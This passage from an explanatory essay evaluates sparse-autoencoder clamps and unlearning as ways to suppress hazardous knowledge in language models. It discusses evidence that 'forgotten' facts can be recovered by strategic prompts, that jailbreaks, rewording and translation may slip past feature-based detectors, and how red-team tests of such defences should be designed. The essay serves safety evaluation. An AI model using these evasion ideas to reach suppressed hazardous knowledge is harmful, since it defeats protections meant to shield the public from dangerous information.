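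Within those limits, the clamp remains effective. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the model's activations, which changed little in direction or size during fine-tuning, so the old features continued to detect the subject. However, when Guardrails was active during training, MMLU accuracy declined moderately in the later epochs.

The slow recovery doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training with Guardrails active forces the model to build new circuits instead of reactivating suppressed knowledge, citing a higher training loss on WMDP than on MMLU. But the clamp disrupts the model on hazardous questions, so the loss would be higher there even if all the knowledge remained. The model also trained on the test questions, so its score could rise under either explanation. It would help to divide the questions into unrelated halves, train on one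 and test on the other. It would also help to compare the model with one that never learned the subject. If the model with Guardrails needs far less training to reach the same score, it probably still has much of the knowledge.

### When hiding the knowledge is enough

Defenders of suppression can reply that many developers don't need deletion. Users who reach a model only through a website or API can't remove a clamp or inspect the layers behind it, so they can't use knowledge that the model still stores but never outputs.

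Suppression has an advantage over deletion because a company can lift it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research by AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, gives the example of virology, which can help one person create a vaccine and another design a pathogen. The research goals include limiting access to such knowledge as precisely as possible and letting trusted users keep it. A company can leave a clamp off for approved accounts, so a vaccine researcher could still use knowledge that deletion would have removed for everyone.

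Li and colleagues originally proposed unlearning for companies that keep their weights private and offer the model only through an interface. They argued that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The argument assumes that unlearning deletes the knowledge. If the knowledge is only hidden, a jailbreak might still reach it, so the company has to test whether prompts can get past the suppression and show that they can't.

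*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study at Microsoft Research, found that models which had passed standard tests of forgetting could still reveal the supposedly forgotten information when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is a maximum, and typical rates may have been much lower, but the attack requires only prompts, so limiting users to an interface doesn't prevent it.

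There is little evidence of this kind for SAE methods. SSPU stayed at or below chance on questions reworded as jailbreaks, and the model with the refusal clamp produced only gibberish when given an adversarial suffix. Neither test shows how the method would fare against attackers who know how it works and can adapt. This is a particular concern for Guardrails, because its detector depends on the share of active tokens, which a prompt's wording can change. Muhamed and colleagues argue that attacks that disguise a model's activations are less effective without access to its internals, which is plausible but doesn't replace a test.

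A convincing test would give skilled people the same access as customers, including any fine-tuning service, and enough time to adapt to the defence. Specialists would then grade the model's written answers for usable hazardous information, which can't be measured by the letter it picks on a multiple-choice question or by how it ranks the options. The test should include reworded and translated questions, because the selected features may not fire on them.

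If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that relies on suppression therefore needs to see far more than a few hundred attacks fail, or to have some way to notice and stop users who keep trying.

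If the claim is only that users can't get the information, a filter that refuses hazardous questions is a direct alternative to the clamp, and the same attackers should also try to get past it.
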